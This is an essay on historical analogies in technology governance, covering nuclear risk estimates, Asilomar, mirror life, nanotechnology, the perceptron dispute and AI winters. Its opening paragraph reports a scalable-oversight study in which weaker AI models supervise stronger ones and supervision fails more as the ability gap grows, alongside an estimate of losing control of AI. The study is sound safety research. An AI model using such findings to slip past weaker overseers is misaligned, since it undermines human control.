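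In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three colleagues named a measure of AI risk after Compton. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that a race to AGI ends with humanity losing control of the Earth. To study it, the researchers had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in games such as debates and searches for flaws hidden in computer code, and estimated how much less often supervision succeeds as the gap in ability grows. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a rating scale like the one used in chess, supervision succeeded at best about 52 percent of the time. Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant was above 90 percent.

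The analogy is sound when used to make a demand of AI companies: anyone about to take a step that could kill everyone should first work out the danger, show others their reasoning, and decide how much risk is too much. Compton's memoir illustrates this rule well enough without the three-in-a-million figure, and the rule doesn't depend on the story being true.

The analogy gives no support to the estimate of 90 percent. The Los Alamos physicists were comparing two rates of energy flow, and they knew the laws that governed both. Nobody has comparable equations for predicting whether people will keep control of an AI system. To extend results from games to the fate of the Earth, Tegmark had to assume that real-world supervision resembles the games and that developers will rely on it while racing ahead. Those assumptions may be reasonable, but the estimate depends mostly on them. Setting 90 percent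 beside three in a million also makes the two look like results of the same kind of calculation, when the first is a researcher's judgement and the second is a limit that a novelist reported.

### Uses that do not need a close likeness

Hatz offers the fullest defence of nuclear analogies. She searched academic databases and the web for works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and reviewed 43 of them. Critics usually object that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons, since it is software, private companies develop it, it changes quickly, and it has many ordinary uses. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they matter mainly to someone who wants to copy a nuclear policy, and that most of the scholars were using nuclear history for other purposes.

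Some writers on AI have borrowed concepts from nuclear strategists, who spent decades working out what makes a stand-off stable. Those concepts can help to describe a different stand-off. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

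Others looked for cautionary lessons. Ord concluded from the Soviet spying at Los Alamos that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. He reasoned that the main ideas would leak even under wartime security, so rivals would be close behind and there would be little time left. Hatz adds that people can also learn from the differences between the two technologies, by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

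The analogy can also widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have sounded naive, including international ownership of the world's most dangerous technology. Officials are mistaken about history if they dismiss a similar idea for AI on the grounds that no great power would ever consider it.

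This last use is the most secure because it doesn't depend on uranium and software being alike. But it doesn't show that such plans can succeed, and the plans in question failed. A favourite analogy can also narrow the discussion. Fujimoto and Benz relied on nuclear arms control alone because comparisons with telecommunications standards or chemical weapons treaties would have "fragmented" their argument. They openly put clarity ahead of precision, but a reader who wants to know what might work for AI would be better served by including the other comparisons.

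Borrowed concepts are safe as long as people treat them as hypotheses. Mutual assured destruction depended on each side knowing it could not escape retaliation. The AI version works only if a government can tell that a rival is close to dominance and can reach the data centres in time to stop it. Borrowing the name makes it easy to assume that both conditions hold, but only evidence about AI can show whether they do.

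Cautionary lessons require the two cases to be more alike than Hatz allows. The argument that we should not lock in one country's lead because doing so doomed the Baruch Plan is causal, just like the argument that we should build an agency because one stopped the spread of the bomb. The first argument fails if Stalin would have refused any plan. Ord's lesson similarly assumes that AI secrets leak about as fast as atomic ones did. A warning can still be worth heeding on weaker evidence than a recommendation if the precaution has few downsides. For example, starting safety research early is a good idea even if no secrets leak.

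Hatz limited the 43 works to those that engaged closely with the nuclear record and made recommendations for AI. A scholar who studied the record and decided that it had nothing to offer would probably have made no recommendations, and so would have been left out. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the analogy, but not of how often it leads them to the right answer.

A forecast of whether an AI inspectorate would succeed needs a larger reference class than one agency. The review points to other bodies that scholars have studied, such as those that oversee civil aviation and financial standards, and to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The biological weapons treaty, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, has no inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, although chemicals, like chips, have many innocent uses and many private owners. Its record is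 probably a better guide to inspecting AI than the IAEA's, but far fewer people cite it.

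## Asilomar and genetically modified crops as models for new technologies

After Hiroshima, governments took about 25 years to arrange general nuclear inspections. Biologists acted much faster on recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different sources. Scientists paused some of this work in 1974. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met to discuss it at the Asilomar conference centre in California. In less than four days, they agreed to resume most of the paused work under safety rules.

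When a new technology looks dangerous, people often cite Asilomar as a case in which scientists foresaw a danger, stopped voluntarily, governed themselves and earned the public's trust. The scientists did foresee a possible danger and stop, but a government funder enforced their rules, and the public dispute grew worse after the meeting. A university had also already applied for a patent on the technique.

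### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from the monkey virus SV40 to DNA that could multiply inside the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course. An instructor there, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg, who later shelved the experiment. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that Mertz had broader doubts and gave up the project partly because she thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for the public's benefit.

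By 1973 a newly found enzyme had made it easy to join DNA, and biologists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Berg led the resulting committee. In July 1974 it asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or other cells. The pause was partial, because the committee asked researchers only to think carefully before using other animal DNA. According to Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Berg later wrote that every academic and industrial laboratory observed the pause.

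### Who attended and what they discussed

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest account of the meeting. Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral historian, because he issued the federal guidelines that followed as director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. But his account is often unflattering. Berg drew up the final list of guests, about 90 of them American and 60 from 12 other countries. Four lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

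Berg recalled that the organisers encouraged non-scientists to take part. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, objects that outside critics from public health, laboratory staff and environmental groups had no voice. This is slightly overstated, because Ephraim Anderson of Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service attended and was one of the fiercest critics. But Anderson thought the proposed rules came from people with too little experience of dangerous microbes, and nobody represented the residents or technicians who might have wanted stricter rules.

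The organisers also kept the agenda narrow. One of them, David Baltimore, opened the meeting by setting aside two subjects, the genetic alteration of people and biological warfare. On the third day, participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People, which argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The participants did not formally discuss the letter at the meeting.

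These wider questions were already familiar. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about 80 people stayed up until midnight debating genetic engineering after Berg described his plan. In one account, quoted in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), the students talked about ethics and Berg, who wanted to discuss health hazards, could not get a word in. Berg himself recalled, in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, that they discussed hazards and prospects. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how a medical magazine tried in 1973 to reassure readers that human genetic engineering meant "No Brave New World".

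The organisers therefore knew what they were leaving out, and they had a practical reason. Biologists could hope to agree on laboratory safety by the end of the meeting, but not on the future of human heredity. Leaving out weapons looks worse in retrospect. Cobb notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, did not attend. Five Soviet scientists did, while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. A session on weapons would probably not have exposed the programme, but it might have made the participants less confident that accidents were the main danger.

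### The rules and who enforced them

The organisers set out the rules in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), on the principle that the strength of the precautions should match the estimated risk.

| Risk level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
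| Low | Using DNA from cold-blooded animals and simpler organisms | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Using DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air |

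The Asilomar statement called for some experiments to wait until better precautions existed, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. It admits that the risk estimates were partly intuition and that biologists knew little about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab.

The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner helped to break the deadlock at the meeting by championing the idea that researchers could use bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die if they escaped. The organisers thought this could make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude".

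Fear of outside control also helped. On the last evening the lawyers described how injured workers might sue and the Department of Labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next day Berg put the statement to a vote, although Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique, protested that he had not seen the final wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause seven months earlier.

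The day after the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The scientists had written most of the policy, but it was enforceable because a laboratory that ignored it could lose its grants. Some researchers still broke the rules. Yi reports a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene, and Toumey describes a Harvard biologist who had to stop work after using materials that the NIH had not yet approved.

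### The dispute in Cambridge

In the month the NIH issued its guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing about Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. He asked "who the hell" the scientists thought they were to spend taxpayers' money on research that taxpayers could not question. The city council temporarily halted the work and appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor. After questioning scientists for months, the panel recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards, and the council wrote these terms into law. By 1981, six cities in three states had similar laws.

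Toumey calls the process a ritual humiliation of the Harvard scientists. But the residents reached much the same conclusion as the biologists at Asilomar, which is evidence against the fear that public involvement would have ended the research. One city full of universities may not be typical.

The dispute also weakens the claim that Asilomar won the public's trust. According to Fredrickson, scientists and the public largely reconciled only after about five years of anger and anxiety. If the meeting did win trust, it did so slowly, and the citizens' panel and local laws may have helped.

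### Success or missed opportunity

In 2008, Berg still regarded the meeting as a success. He thought that the many journalists there had increased public trust, and that scientists in publicly funded institutions should respond to a new danger early, before companies dominate the field. Vermeer also describes Asilomar as a widely recognised example of successful governance under uncertainty.

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the politics of biology, thinks the story told about Asilomar does harm. It presents scientists as seeing the future first while the law lags behind, so it seems natural for scientists to decide which questions matter and when everyone else should hear about them. In 2015, the Harvard science and law scholar Sheila Jasanoff, Hurlbut and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha argued that the meeting reduced a broad public question to laboratory safety. Shobita Parthasarathy, who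 studies technology policy, calls Asilomar a missed opportunity because it neglected environmental, economic and ethical concerns that came up again with genetically modified crops.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Berg claims that the participants at the meeting solved the problem they chose to address, and the critics object to that choice. The narrow agenda probably explains both why the participants agreed quickly and what their agreement lacked.

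It is harder to show that the omissions caused the later conflict over crops. The United States and Europe both adopted recombinant DNA rules after Asilomar, and the meeting may have left both without a forum for discussing crops. But by 2003 modified varieties covered about four fifths of American soya fields, while the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. The lack of a forum cannot by itself explain this difference. One likely cause is "mad cow" disease. In 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that people had probably caught it from beef.

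### What the missing disaster shows

Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research in the 50 years since the meeting. Critics can take this as proof that the pause was needless, and admirers can credit the rules for it. Fredrickson thinks that anyone judging Asilomar must ignore both the absence of harm and the benefits of the research, because the participants knew about neither. That is the right way to judge the decision itself. Biologists who could not predict how their organisms would behave had good reason to wait a few months, particularly as the pause covered only some experiments.

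The absence of harm is still evidence about how dangerous the experiments were. As with other warnings that might have been self-defeating, we can check what happened when people took fewer precautions. The NIH relaxed its rules substantially from the end of 1978. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, accidents should have become more common as more laboratories worked with less protection. Direct tests also suggested that the danger was low. Scientists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ, and in 1979 researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not infect mice.

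As with past technologies, a clean record only sets an upper limit on the likely risk. A thousand independent experiments without an accident would be compatible with a risk of up to 0.3 percent per experiment, and a million would be compatible with a risk of up to three in a million. These limits apply only to experiments like those already carried out. The record is much weaker evidence about the risk from large cultures of bacteria with toxin genes, the kind of work the Asilomar statement deferred.

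The best argument for the Asilomar rules is that people could loosen them as they learned more. The organisers wrote that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected, and they called for regular reassessment. People who cite the meeting to support a permanent ban leave this out, and so do people who call it a needless panic.

### Three later meetings

People usually attribute the success of the 1975 meeting to three conditions: few laboratories could do the work, public bodies paid for it, and hardly anyone stood to make money. Yi shows that the third condition was already doubtful. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting, and Berg knew about the effort. Herbert Boyer, who spoke at Asilomar, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The table shows how far the three conditions held in 1975 and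 in three later cases, and adds a fourth condition that people mention less often.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Gene editing, 2015 | AI, 2017 | Mirror life, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories | Yes, but the number was growing fast | No | Only for the most advanced systems | Yes, and none could yet make a whole organism |
| Public funders | Yes | Partly, but not for American embryo research | No, companies led the field | Mostly |
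| Little commercial stake | Only partly | No | No | Yes, except for drugs made of mirror-image molecules |
| Barriers can contain a mistake | Yes, for most experiments | Not once a child carries the change | Uncertain | Doubtful |

In January 2015 Berg and Baltimore joined a small meeting in Napa, California, about CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes. They and their colleagues urged scientists not to use it yet on embryos that would become children, whose descendants would inherit the changes. An international summit that Baltimore chaired in December reached a similar conclusion. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. Vermeer calls the episode a failure of governance, especially because other researchers knew of the work and did not stop it.

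In 1976 the NIH attached conditions to its research grants, but it could not do that here because Congress bars federal funding for research that destroys human embryos or puts them at risk. The question was also different. *Trust in Science* (2017) identifies uncertainty about how the new DNA would behave as central to the Asilomar discussions. Experiments could reduce that uncertainty, but even if the method is safe, they cannot settle whether parents should choose their descendants' genes.

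The 2017 meeting on AI was held at Asilomar but used little of the original conference's method. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, invited researchers and company leaders there in January and published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of the participants who voted. One principle was that developers should co-operate to avoid cutting corners on safety. But nobody had paused any work, sorted experiments by risk or found a funder to enforce the principles. In March 2023 the institute cited them in an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the leading companies did not pause.

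Vermeer suggests that the genetic engineering model might suit AI systems that are dangerous but easy to obtain. That seems doubtful, because the model relied on researchers' need for public grants. Anyone who wants to apply it to AI companies has to find something else that those companies cannot do without.

About 300 people attended the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Its organisers invited ethicists and social scientists as well as biologists, and put biological weapons on the programme. The treaty banning such weapons took effect a month after the original meeting, which may have been an additional reason to include them. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states made the treaty.

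The participants also discussed mirror life. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a bacterium made of the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should make one without strong evidence that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project, much as Berg had given up his.

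Mirror life fits the first three conditions better than gene editing or AI does, and perhaps better than recombinant DNA did, but it may not meet the fourth. In 1975 biologists could resume work behind barriers, observe the results and then relax the barriers. If a single escaped mirror bacterium could spread without limit, biologists could not safely learn by making one. The Asilomar precedent therefore supports stopping early, while few people have anything to lose, but not resuming the work afterwards.

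### Choosing a precedent for nanotechnology

Recombinant DNA was a definite technique, but nanotechnology, which governments began to fund heavily around 2000, could mean a set of laboratory methods, a class of materials or a whole scientific frontier. In *Take a Little Risk?*, McCray and Eardley-Pryor describe how its supporters and opponents both drew comparisons with earlier controversies. In *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2*, McCray sets out four of these comparisons. Each was based on a different idea of what nanotechnology was and suggested a different policy.

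| Idea of nanotechnology | Precedent | Policy it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| A promising product that the public might reject | Genetically modified crops | Study the risks and address public concerns early |
| A new and possibly toxic material | Asbestos | Test for toxicity, protect workers and strengthen chemicals law |
| An invisible substance spreading around the world | Fallout from nuclear tests | Ban it |
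| A set of laboratory techniques | Recombinant DNA | Issue guidelines for research |

The chemist Vicki Colvin made the comparison with crops at a congressional hearing in April 2003, warning that a technology could go from "wow" to "yuck" to bankruptcy. McCray replies that genetic engineering met criticism from the start and that the large agricultural companies prospered anyway. Congressman David Wu said at the same hearing that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere was in many respects a ban on experimentation.

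Interests also influenced the choice of precedent. McCray notes that the recombinant DNA precedent appealed particularly to entrepreneurs because the NIH had issued guidelines instead of binding regulations. Such guidelines apply to people who accept federal money, so a policy copied from them could fail to cover private companies, which were soon selling products containing nanomaterials.

Toumey picked recombinant DNA for another reason, which was that it had attracted extravagant promises, as nanotechnology had. Toumey argued that such promises frighten people as well as excite them, and warned that nanotechnology could provoke a reaction as ugly as the one in Cambridge if its developers were also careless about safety. No comparable revolt followed, which shows that hype alone is not enough to cause one. This doesn't refute the warning, because it also depended on developers being careless.

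The asbestos comparison was the most useful because it rested on a property that scientists could test. Asbestos is dangerous largely because its fibres are long, thin and durable, so the body's scavenger cells cannot engulf and remove them. Some carbon nanotubes have the same shape. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that long ones caused inflammation and scarring like those from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The analogy therefore holds for some nanotubes but is no reason to worry about nanotechnology in general.

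In 1991 an American court overturned most of a federal ban on asbestos because the Environmental Protection Agency had not shown that the ban was the "least burdensome" option. McCray concluded that if the agency could not ban a material proven to kill people, the law needed reform before it could deal with new materials. This argument did not depend on nanotubes being harmful. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

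### The case for using several analogies

McCray recommends a well-chosen set of analogies over any single one. Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg, who studied public discussions of nanotechnology in Austria, goes further and welcomes analogies that contradict one another. She argues that each comparison brings up an issue the others miss, and that talking about past technologies keeps a discussion from drifting into science fiction. But she stresses that people choose analogies to persuade, so she wants them to make their comparisons openly, say what they are trying to achieve and let others challenge the comparisons.

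Her own material shows why this could help. European officials saw the fight over genetically modified crops as a failure they should not repeat, so they funded public dialogues about nanotechnology. Members of the public who took part often saw the fight over crops as a success, in which ordinary people had resisted powerful companies. An official who knew only the first interpretation would have misunderstood what the participants wanted.

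At a public debate in Vienna in 2012, the moderator asked whether the fascination with nanotechnology resembled the early fascination with radioactivity. A consumer advocate preferred a comparison with asbestos, and a student brought up thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects. A politician answered that regulators had improved drug licensing since then, but could not guarantee that nothing similar would happen again. The analogies prompted a frank admission of the limits of regulation, which a general question about safety might not have done.

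This is good evidence that analogies get people talking about relevant matters. It does not show that they reach better judgements, because Schwarz-Plaschg did not compare groups that used several analogies with groups that used one or none. Using several analogies also does not guarantee a fair selection. The Vienna panel had several precedents, but radioactivity, asbestos, thalidomide and the ozone-destroying chemicals that the politician also mentioned are all famous for the harm they did. For a fairer range, a moderator would also have had to mention materials that people once feared but that turned out to be harmless, which are much harder to think of.

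## The perceptron dispute and the AI winters

AI researchers also argue from the history of their own field, and two stories are especially popular. In one, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology killed research on neural networks in 1969 with a mistaken proof, although neural networks later became the basis of nearly all modern AI. In the other, AI goes through cycles of hype and collapse, so another collapse, or "AI winter", is due. The first story appeals to people who think critics underestimate AI, and the second to people who think its supporters oversell it.

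### What a perceptron can compute

A neural network is a set of simple connected units that learns from examples. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built an early one, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. In July 1958 he showed reporters a simulated perceptron that correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes the *New York Times* report that the Navy expected such a machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

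The simplest perceptron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies them by adjustable weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

The perceptron changes its weights slightly whenever its output is wrong. Rosenblatt claimed, correctly, that if any set of weights can do a task, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. But for some tasks no such weights exist. The standard example is the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

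| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. The last row requires the opposite, so no weights work. On a graph, the four pairs of inputs are the corners of a square, and a perceptron outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. The two corners that need a 1 are diagonally opposite, and any line with both of them on the same side has at least one of the other corners on that side too.

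One more layer solves the problem. One unit fires when at least one input is 1, and another fires when both are. A final unit fires when the first does and the second does not. Researchers had known since the 1940s that layered networks could compute any logical function, but they lacked a good way for a layered network to learn its own weights.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* is mainly about machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, fed by fixed detectors that each cover part of an image. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can compute parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, only if at least one detector covers the whole image. For two points, parity is the exclusive-or function. They also proved that no perceptron can tell whether a figure is all in one piece if each detector is limited to a fixed number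 of points, regardless of the size of the image.

These proofs are correct. Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof about networks with more adjustable layers. They wrote of their intuition that extending the perceptron to such networks would be "sterile", and described confirming or rejecting this intuition as an important research problem. The intuition turned out to be wrong. The popular story combines the correct proofs and the wrong intuition into a single mistaken proof.

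### How the dispute closed and reopened

Research on neural networks was in trouble well before the book appeared. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of 15 unsolved problems, including the lack of an efficient way to train the earlier layers of a network. He also acknowledged that a simple perceptron compared figures by the parts of the image they covered, not by their shapes, so it could not recognise a square on the left and a square on the right as the same figure. According to Olazaran, the two other main American projects were also in crisis by the mid-1960s. Bernard Widrow's group turned successfully to filters and antennas, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute moved on to a robot that used the rival symbolic approach, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

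The book's date does not clear Minsky and Papert of responsibility, because Minsky had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961 and argued with Rosenblatt at conferences before that. The quarrel was partly about money. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get funds for bigger machines but didn't seem to be getting anywhere. Papert admitted in 1988 that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had thought misleading projects were wasting funds.

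Their side was also better funded. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world, mostly at MIT and Stanford.

*A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that AI researchers came to treat the proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI was becoming established and its proponents needed to justify its position. Neural networks were still excluded in 1983, when Elaine Rich dismissed them in two sentences of a leading textbook, and researchers who continued to work on them often called their work pattern recognition or machine learning (*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM).

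Olazaran thinks that technical superiority can't explain how such a dispute ends, since superiority is what the two sides are arguing about. That claim seems too strong in this case. Rosenblatt's own list shows that his machines lacked a training method, regardless of who controlled the funding. But technical failure doesn't fully explain the outcome either, because symbolic AI kept its sponsors despite missing its own targets by a wide margin. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, said in 1960 that within much less than 25 years machines would be able to do every job in an organisation.

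The dispute reopened in the 1980s, when researchers found a practical way to train several layers. Rosenblatt's units either fired or did not, so a small change to a weight deep in the network usually left the output unchanged and did not show what to correct. The new method, backpropagation, uses units whose output changes smoothly. A computer can work backwards from the final error, calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and adjust them all. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986, although others had worked out versions of it earlier. After this revival, AI researchers rewrote the official history of the dispute.

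In *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert), Papert mocked the new version as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one of them modeled on the brain.

The book may have delayed the success of neural networks by some years, but it cannot account for all of the four decades that passed first. Backpropagation needs only calculus, so a better-funded field might have found it in the 1960s or 1970s. But large networks also need a lot of computing power. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that special hardware for neural networks would have been unaffordable then, because early computers worked by reusing a small amount of expensive circuitry. The networks that convinced most of the field, from 2012 onwards, ran on cheap graphics chips and learned from more than a million labelled pictures.

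### The downturn of the 1970s

Histories of AI often date a first winter from about 1974 to 1980 and blame it on a British report. The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, had asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an independent assessment. He described the *Lighthill Report* (1972) as a lay person's view after two months of reading. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), Lighthill praised work on factory automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but dismissed research on intelligent machines for their own sake. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill cited many authors but no specific papers.

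The report was also less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) showed that the council had steered it beforehand. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, so he may have needed little steering.

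Haigh doubts that the report caused an international collapse, or that one took place. American funding did change in 1973, but because Congress, worried about the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War, barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use. This hurt the few laboratories that had received large grants with few conditions. Members of these laboratories also wrote much of the field's history. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, similarly observes that most accounts of AI come from insiders with a narrowly American perspective.

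To look beyond those laboratories, Haigh counted the members of the AI group in the main American computing society. The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, much faster than the society as a whole. These numbers show that interest in AI was spreading, but they don't measure budgets or results. The best-equipped laboratories probably lost money while the group gained members.

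### The collapse of expert systems

Historians agree much more about the downturn of the late 1980s. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from interviews with specialists. The best-known one, XCON, worked out how to assemble the computers that customers ordered from the manufacturer DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Governments also funded AI, partly because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began a large programme and promised that it would produce self-driving military vehicles.

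A year later Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case to a conference of AI researchers. He said that within five years the vehicles might fail, the Japanese government might give up, the start-ups might go bankrupt, and nobody would be able to get money for AI. Some people already called this the "AI winter", after nuclear winter. McDermott thought it unlikely, but much of it had happened by the end of the decade.

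Expert systems failed commercially because they were expensive to maintain. Companies that had bought them to save on experts had to hire other experts to keep the rules up to date. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff doing this. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, so DEC probably still saved more than it spent, but few companies could afford such a team. Relational databases started in much the same way, with bold ideas, academic prototypes and start-ups, but became a lasting industry because ordinary companies could use them.

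Haigh calls what followed a two-decade slump. Mentions of AI in English-language books had fallen by more than two thirds by 2010. But AI research and funding in South Korea kept growing into the early 1990s, and work on speech recognition and machine learning continued under other names. The collapse was therefore worst for one kind of product and for the name "AI".

### Is another winter due?

Two downturns are too few to establish a cycle, so anyone predicting a third has to argue from causes. Haigh argues that early AI was vulnerable because it depended on a few laboratories, needed expensive computers and produced little that anyone could sell. Researchers had to keep persuading a handful of sponsors that spectacular success was close. People who apply this history to the present assume that AI still depends on promises in the same way.

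| | Early 1970s | Late 1980s | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | A few government agencies | Governments, and companies buying expert systems | Customers and private investors |
| What they have to go on | Demonstrations and promises | Some real savings, and promises | Large sales, measured abilities, and promises |
| What ended the boom, or could end it | New rules and priorities in government | Upkeep that most customers could not manage | Customers leaving, progress stalling or investors losing patience |

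Critics have been predicting a downturn for years. In May 2018 the computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski wrote that an AI winter was well on its way, citing the troubles of self-driving cars. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was hitting a wall. In November 2024 the commentator Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checked this against the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue rose by 22 percent in 2025 and by 30 percent in the first half of 2026. This growth refutes the claim that Meta was dying, but it is weaker evidence that AI itself is profitable, because most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising.

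Judging sceptics by a few famous mistakes would be unfair. Todd (2026) provides a broader test in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

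| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

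Todd, a writer who expected fast progress, chose which forecasts to discuss, and they cover only a short period. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, which matters to sceptics. But the revenue figure is directly relevant to the winter analogy, because there were almost no AI products to sell in the 1970s, whereas two companies now sell more in a year than superforecasters expected.

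Measurements of ability show no sign of a stall either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

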